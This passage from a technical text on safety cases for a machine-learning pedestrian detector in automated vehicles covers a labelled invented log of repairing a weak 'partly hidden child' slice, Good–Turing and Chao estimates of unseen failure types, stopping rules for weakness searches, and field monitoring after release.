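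- E2: on the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.

The intended conclusion is that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians in the ODD. When Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formal logic, they found that this did not follow. They had to add two claims before they could prove it with a theorem prover:

- E3: on the training data, the labels always cover the pedestrians.
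- E4: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E4 is mathematically trivial, but E3 is a substantial claim about the labels, and the first version looked convincing without it. E3 might well be false for partly hidden children, because an annotator may draw the box around only the visible head and shoulders.

The gap also affects calculations of confidence in an argument. Someone with complete confidence in E1 and E2 could calculate complete confidence in a conclusion that does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat such a figure as at most an upper bound.

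The proof shows only that the conclusion follows if the claims are true. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that E1 is extremely strong, and no real data set will satisfy it. E2 fails if the detector completely misses even one person in the training data, because there is then no box to enlarge. The enlargement factors also come from the same images that support E2, so new images may need larger factors.

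The approach is still useful for a retrained detector. To conclude that the developers have addressed the weakness on partly hidden children, they need at least these claims:

- On fresh test data, the detector's miss rate for pedestrians labelled "partly hidden child" is within the limit.
- Those labels are right, and such children do not carry other labels instead.
- The children in the test data are representative of those on the road.
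- The vehicle can tolerate a miss rate at the limit for this slice.

A retest supports only the first.

### A log entry for one weak slice

This invented entry follows the slice "partly hidden child" from discovery to closure.

| Week | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | **Discovery.** A search of all single attributes and pairs finds that model 4.2 misses 1,000 of 2,000 partly hidden children (50%), against 3.47% of all pedestrians. |
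| 2 | **Confirmation.** The verification team tests 400 different children from new recordings. Model 4.2 misses 196 (49%). |
| 3 | **Cause.** Analysts match the children with partly hidden adults at the same distance, in the same light and with the same visible area. The model misses 11% of these adults. Visible area explains part of the difference, but most of it remains. |
| 4 | **Decision and criterion.** The safety manager chooses "reduced and guarded against at run time". The new model may miss at most 10% of partly hidden children, the highest rate that the braking analysis tolerates at 30 km/h. The car must keep to that speed beside parked cars. No other slice's miss rate may rise by more than two points. The developers may submit two models, and each must meet the 10% limit with 97.5% confidence. |
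| 5–9 | **Repair.** The developers add 6,000 training images of partly hidden children and retrain. |
| 10 | **First submission.** The verification team tests model 4.3 on 600 other children, whose images the developers have never seen. It misses 66 (11%). The team tells the developers only that the model failed. |
| 14 | **Second submission.** Model 4.4 misses 42 of the same 600 (7%), with an upper bound of 9.4%, and passes. Model 4.2 misses 297 of them (49.5%). |
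| 15 | **Side effects.** Both models run on the test data for the other 161 slices. The largest rise is for wheelchair users at night, from 3.0% to 3.8%. |
| 16 | **Run-time guard.** In 300 test drives past parked cars, the car slows down in time in 297. On 300 stretches without parked cars, it slows down needlessly on 12. |
| 17 | **Closure.** The safety manager closes the entry for model 4.4 and the current camera only. The remaining 7% goes into the residual risk assessment. Any retraining, change of camera or field report of a missed partly hidden child reopens the entry. |

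An assessor can see that the criterion was set before the repair and that the fall from 49.5% to 7% was measured on the same children, so neither the winner's curse nor an easier test set can explain it. The assessor can also see that the developers needed two attempts and that the confidence level accounts for both attempts.

An assessor should still question the entry, which records neither a label check for the 600 children nor the number of streets they came from. If most of them stood behind parked cars on the same three streets, the upper bound of 9.4% is too low. The assessor should also ask what happened in the three drives in which the car failed to slow down. If a tall van caused the guard to fail each time, the guard may fail in the places where a child is hardest to see.

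## When to stop searching and what risk remains

The log for partly hidden children ends with a miss rate of 7%, which goes into the residual risk assessment. That assessment must also allow for weaknesses that nobody has found, and someone has to decide when further searching is no longer worth the effort. Both matters fall under P6, the premise that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Two claims about risk

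In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE proposed splitting the safety argument for an AI component into two claims near the top:

- The failure rate is below a fixed target, with a stated statistical confidence.
- The developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle that safety engineers abbreviate as ALARP.

The target can come from several criteria, such as that a technical system must not noticeably add to people's existing risk of death, or that automated vehicles should cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. In the group's example, a mobile robot has to recognise when a person signals that it may go first, and the target is that it wrongly detects this signal in at most one of *N* cases. The group suggests that the chance of wrongly concluding that the robot meets this target might have to be below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 9.2 × *N* tests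 even if none of them failed.

Neither claim can replace the other. The group mentions a traffic sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong. That may be the best anyone can reasonably do, but a car that ignores one stop sign in 200 is not safe. The invented detector's average of 3.47% meets a limit of 4%, but 6,000 extra training images would help it miss far fewer partly hidden children. Only the ALARP claim obliges the developers to collect those images.

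Fixed targets are hard to meet with machine learning. The strictest safety integrity level allows between 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 in 100,000, while typical classification models are wrong between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 1,000 (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). Developers who cannot reach the target may be tempted to rely on the ALARP claim alone.

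In the group's scheme, work that looks for ways to improve the model, such as slice search, supports only the ALARP claim, and the final test on unused data supports only the claim that the model meets its target. When a slice search finds nothing, the safety case therefore has to show only that more searching would bring little benefit for its cost, not that no weak slices exist. This is easier to support, but the target is then the only protection for people in slices the search missed. A target for average performance can't protect them, so the target also needs limits for particular groups, such as children.

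### Why "nothing new lately" is a poor stop rule

The Fraunhofer group could not find well-founded targets for individual measures, so it proposes monitoring what each activity achieves for its cost and stopping when the improvements level off. It concedes that critics could attack this part of the argument because nobody knows enough yet about which measures work best.

Three weeks without a new finding may be a poor reason to stop a slice search. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) examined a similar rule in fuzzing, a kind of software testing that runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs. He found that the time since the last discovery could change by up to four orders of magnitude within minutes, so it poorly predicted how long the next discovery would take. A search can also level off because it has exhausted the dimensions it covers, even if the detector has weaknesses outside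 them.

A better stopping rule estimates what the next round of searching would find. Böhme took the statistics for this from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from the few thousand animals they have caught. Their main assumption is that the rare species in the sample contain almost all the information about the species missing from it.

### Estimating what nobody has found

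Suppose that, before any repair, the developers draw 200 of the invented detector's 6,940 misses at random. People sort each miss into one type, such as "partly hidden child" or "person carrying a ladder", and end up with 40 types. Twelve of them occur once and six occur twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next miss is of a new type is

*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 200 = 6%

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of misses. To see why this works, set aside one of the 200 misses and check whether its type appears among the other 199. For exactly 12 of the 200, it does not. Each miss has taken a turn as the "next" one, and 6% of them were new.

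The detector misses 3.47% of pedestrians, so it misses about 0.06 × 3.47% = 0.21% of pedestrians, or 1 in 480, because of unseen types. It would still miss about that many even if the developers repaired all 40 known types perfectly. If the highest acceptable miss rate for the vehicle is 1 in 1,000, repairing the known types will not be enough.

The 6% includes some misses that no weakness caused, because even a detector that misses every group equally often will occasionally miss someone with a ladder. The estimate is also imprecise. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/*n*. For 200 misses, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about seven percentage points. A common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 11%.

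A second estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns the number of unseen types. If *f*₂ types occur exactly twice, the number of unseen types is at least about

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

If a type turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, the chances of seeing it zero, one or two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. If λ is the same for every type, the expected number of unseen types is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), with the numbers of types seen once (*f*₁) and twice (*f*₂) at their expected values. If some types are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen types can only be larger, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The developers have therefore listed at most about 40 of 52 types (77%), although the listed types account for about 94% of misses.

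### What another round would bring

Böhme also gives a formula for how many new types to expect from *m* further samples. With *f*₀ for the estimated number of unseen types, it is

*f*₀ [1 − (1 − *f*₁ / (*n* *f*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*]

For 100 more misses, this gives about five new types. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a similar extrapolation for the remaining risk. By this method, the share of misses that belong to unseen types would fall from 6% to about 3.6%. The next round should therefore reveal types that account for 2.4% of misses, or about 0.08% of pedestrians. The developers can weigh this benefit against the effort of reviewing the misses and repairing five more types. They should not extrapolate much further, since ecologists usually stop at double the original sample.

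Some types are more dangerous than others, so Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) suggest in *Blind-Spot Mass* that each type be weighted by its consequences. The consequences of an unseen type are unknown, but the types seen once can be used to estimate them. If three of those 12 misses involved a person in the car's path, the chance that the next miss is both new and dangerous is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

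### Experience from software testing and driving scenarios

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images, and treated each path through the program's code as a species:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
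| Estimated share of paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fuzzer had not crashed the program, so any input that would crash it must take a path that the fuzzer had not tried. The chance that the next input takes a new path is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. Böhme suggests continuing after 12 hours and probably stopping after 24. This looks reasonable in hindsight, because six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share by only about two percentage points and found no crashes.

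The total number of paths was harder to estimate. The figures from 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400, and those from 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was too high, although the formula is supposed to give a lower bound, and the second was too low. A developer should not give much weight to the difference between an estimate of 12 unseen types and one of 15.

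Researchers who record traffic for testing automated vehicles have a related problem, which is how to determine whether they have collected enough field data (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019, *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*). *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, the problem of calculating how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a series. The researchers add an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones and calculate how many scenarios they must record to see every category at least once with a stated confidence. If they have recorded that many, they conclude with that confidence that the data contain every category more frequent than the imaginary one.

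This gives developers a clear stopping point, but it depends on how many types of miss they assume exist. If there are 41 types and each makes up 0.5% of misses, a sample of about 1,340 misses has a 95% chance of including all of them. If there are 140 such types, the same sample has only an 84% chance.

### When the estimates fail

All of these methods assume that every sample comes from the same distribution, and a statement about risk requires samples from the distribution in operation. The misses in the test set reflect the mix of pedestrians in that set, not necessarily the mix in operation. A better source of samples is what Zeller and Schnitzer call shadow mode, where the AI function runs during normal operation without controlling the vehicle.

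A slice search breaks this assumption because it is designed to steer towards failures. Suppose the developers notice the partly hidden children and film another 100 misses of such children beside parked cars. The sample grows to 300 and the number of types seen once stays at 12, so the estimate falls from 6% to 4%, although nobody has learned anything about unseen types. Counting every video frame as a separate miss is worse, because if each missed person appears in ten frames, no type occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero.

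Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that steer towards inputs similar to those that reached new code. They found that the standard estimators substantially understated the true risk, and that an engineer might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level. They propose new estimators for fuzzing, but for a detector it is simpler to find weaknesses with a steered search and estimate the remaining risk separately, from a random sample of misses, one per person. Both the search and the random sample have to be repeated after every retraining.

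The types must also stay the same throughout. The estimate is 100% if every missed pedestrian is a separate type, and zero if "missed pedestrian" is the only type. Pal and colleagues show how strongly the definition matters, using recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. Classifying the recordings by activity gave 14 types, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised this to 78. With an even finer classification, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five recordings. Much of that result follows from dividing about 1,500 recordings so finely, although Pal and colleagues present it as evidence of how poorly such data cover real use. They also calculated it from observed frequencies, which give no weight to types that never occurred.

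*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) treats the fragility of such estimates as a problem in its own right. In the running example, a few judgments about which misses share a type change the estimates considerably. If four of the 12 single misses belong to common types, the Good–Turing estimate falls to 4% and Chao's bound to about 5. If a stricter team splits two of the types seen twice into single misses, there are 16 types seen once and four seen twice, and the estimates rise to 8% and 32. Whoever prepares the safety case should therefore set the type definitions before anyone sorts the misses, have two teams sort them independently, and report both results.

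The opposite error occurs when one miss counts towards several types. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which a single unusual input reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. After 100 inputs, the Good–Turing formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3%. In their tests, the standard estimator would have led testers to waste seven times as much time before stopping. If the 12 types seen only once came from just five unusual pedestrians, the developers should likewise use 5/200, or 2.5%.

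### The heavy tail

Koopman has raised a more basic objection. Many weaknesses that are each too rare to find can together carry much of the risk, a situation that statisticians call a heavy tail. The Good–Turing estimate of 6% is compatible with both of these detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen types | 12 | 6,000 |
| Share of misses per unseen type | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Share of misses for all unseen types | 6% | 6% |
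| Further misses needed to expose half of that share | about 140 | about 69,000 |
| Pedestrians needed to observe those misses | 4,000 | 2 million |

For detector A, searching and repairing works well. For detector B, the developers could find and repair a new weakness every week for years with hardly any effect on the total. They cannot tell from Chao's estimate which detector they have, because the estimate is only a lower bound.

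One reply is that the total size of a heavy tail can still be estimated. *Assurances in Software Testing* holds that the Good–Turing estimate works for any distribution of frequencies, and P6 concerns the total risk rather than the number of weaknesses. If the vehicle could tolerate missing 0.5% of pedestrians for unknown reasons, both detectors would pass, since even the upper end of the confidence interval (11% of misses) is 0.38% of pedestrians. This reply is sound if the sample is random and the limit comes from a risk analysis, but it does not help developers whose total is too high.

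Another reply is that rare types may share a cause. People carrying ladders, mattresses and surfboards are three types, but the detector may miss them all because of their unusual outlines. A general measure, such as detecting every obstacle, human or not, as Burton suggests, could then protect people nobody had thought of. Developers can test this by repairing ten of the 18 rare types and measuring the miss rate on the other eight. If that rate hardly changes, the weaknesses are probably separate, and they will have to rely on lower speeds or other sensors.

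### What field monitoring adds

A sample describes traffic at the time of recording, and new things appear on the road later. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for complete ignorance of a relevant aspect of a system, and argues that this uncertainty can never be fully disregarded for autonomous systems in an open environment. Only monitoring in operation can reveal such aspects.

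The vehicle usually has no record of which pedestrians it missed. Developers can look for clues, such as a radar echo without a matching pedestrian detection or a person first detected at close range. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it is another steered search, so developers also need people to label randomly chosen footage to check the estimate of 6%. At a miss rate of 3.47%, the footage would have to contain about 2,900 pedestrians to yield 100 misses.

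*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) describes how to maintain a safety argument after release by attaching safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and exceeding the threshold triggers an analysis of the cause. In the paper's example, the claim is that an automated truck correctly recognises heavy snowfall, which is outside its ODD, and the indicator is how often it fails to do so. Depending on the cause, the developers may adjust the threshold, change the truck or its ODD and revise the argument to match, or correct the template they used to build the argument.

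For a claim about systematic weaknesses, the finding determines which premise to reopen:

| Finding in operation | What it calls into question |
|---|---|
| A known type occurs at the expected rate | Nothing, but the developers keep counting |
| A repaired weakness exceeds its limit | P5 for that slice, and P6 |
| A new weak slice is a combination of the nine attributes | P2, P3 or P4, because the search should have found it |
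| A new weak slice involves an attribute that nobody labelled | P1 |
| Far more misses than predicted are of unlisted types | The estimate of what remains, and P6 |

The last row needs a threshold that allows for the uncertainty of the estimate. If 20 of the first 100 random misses are of unlisted types, the developers should reject the estimate, because this would happen less than 1% of the time even if the true share were 11%.

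Suppose, three months after release, labelled footage shows that the detector misses 45 of 150 people in rain ponchos. If one pedestrian in ten wears a poncho when it rains, the average miss rate in rain is about 6%, above the 4% limit. Retraining on pictures of people in ponchos fixes this weakness. But P1 also failed, so the developers have to ask which other kinds of clothing their list leaves out and repeat the search with the new labels.

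This takes weeks, and the cars are on the road in the meantime. Loba and colleagues insist that the argument must never be invalid after release. The developers therefore have to restrict operation as soon as the claim fails, for example by lowering the speed whenever the rain sensor is active. Decisions like this are easier to make before there is a fleet to slow down, so the safety case should state in advance:

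- which indicators the developers monitor, the threshold for each, and the premise that it tests;
- how much random footage people label, and how soon after recording;
- who decides that a claim has failed, and by what deadline;
- which restriction applies until the developers have restored the claim;
- which changes, such as a new camera or a retrained model, invalidate earlier results without any failure in the field;
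- which thresholds come from the risk analysis and which are first guesses.

The distinction between thresholds matters because Loba and colleagues expect that many early violations will lead developers only to adjust assumptions or thresholds. That is reasonable when the threshold is a guess about how often the radar and the camera disagree. But if the 10% limit for partly hidden children comes from the braking analysis, the developers may relax it only after they redo that analysis and an assessor accepts the result.
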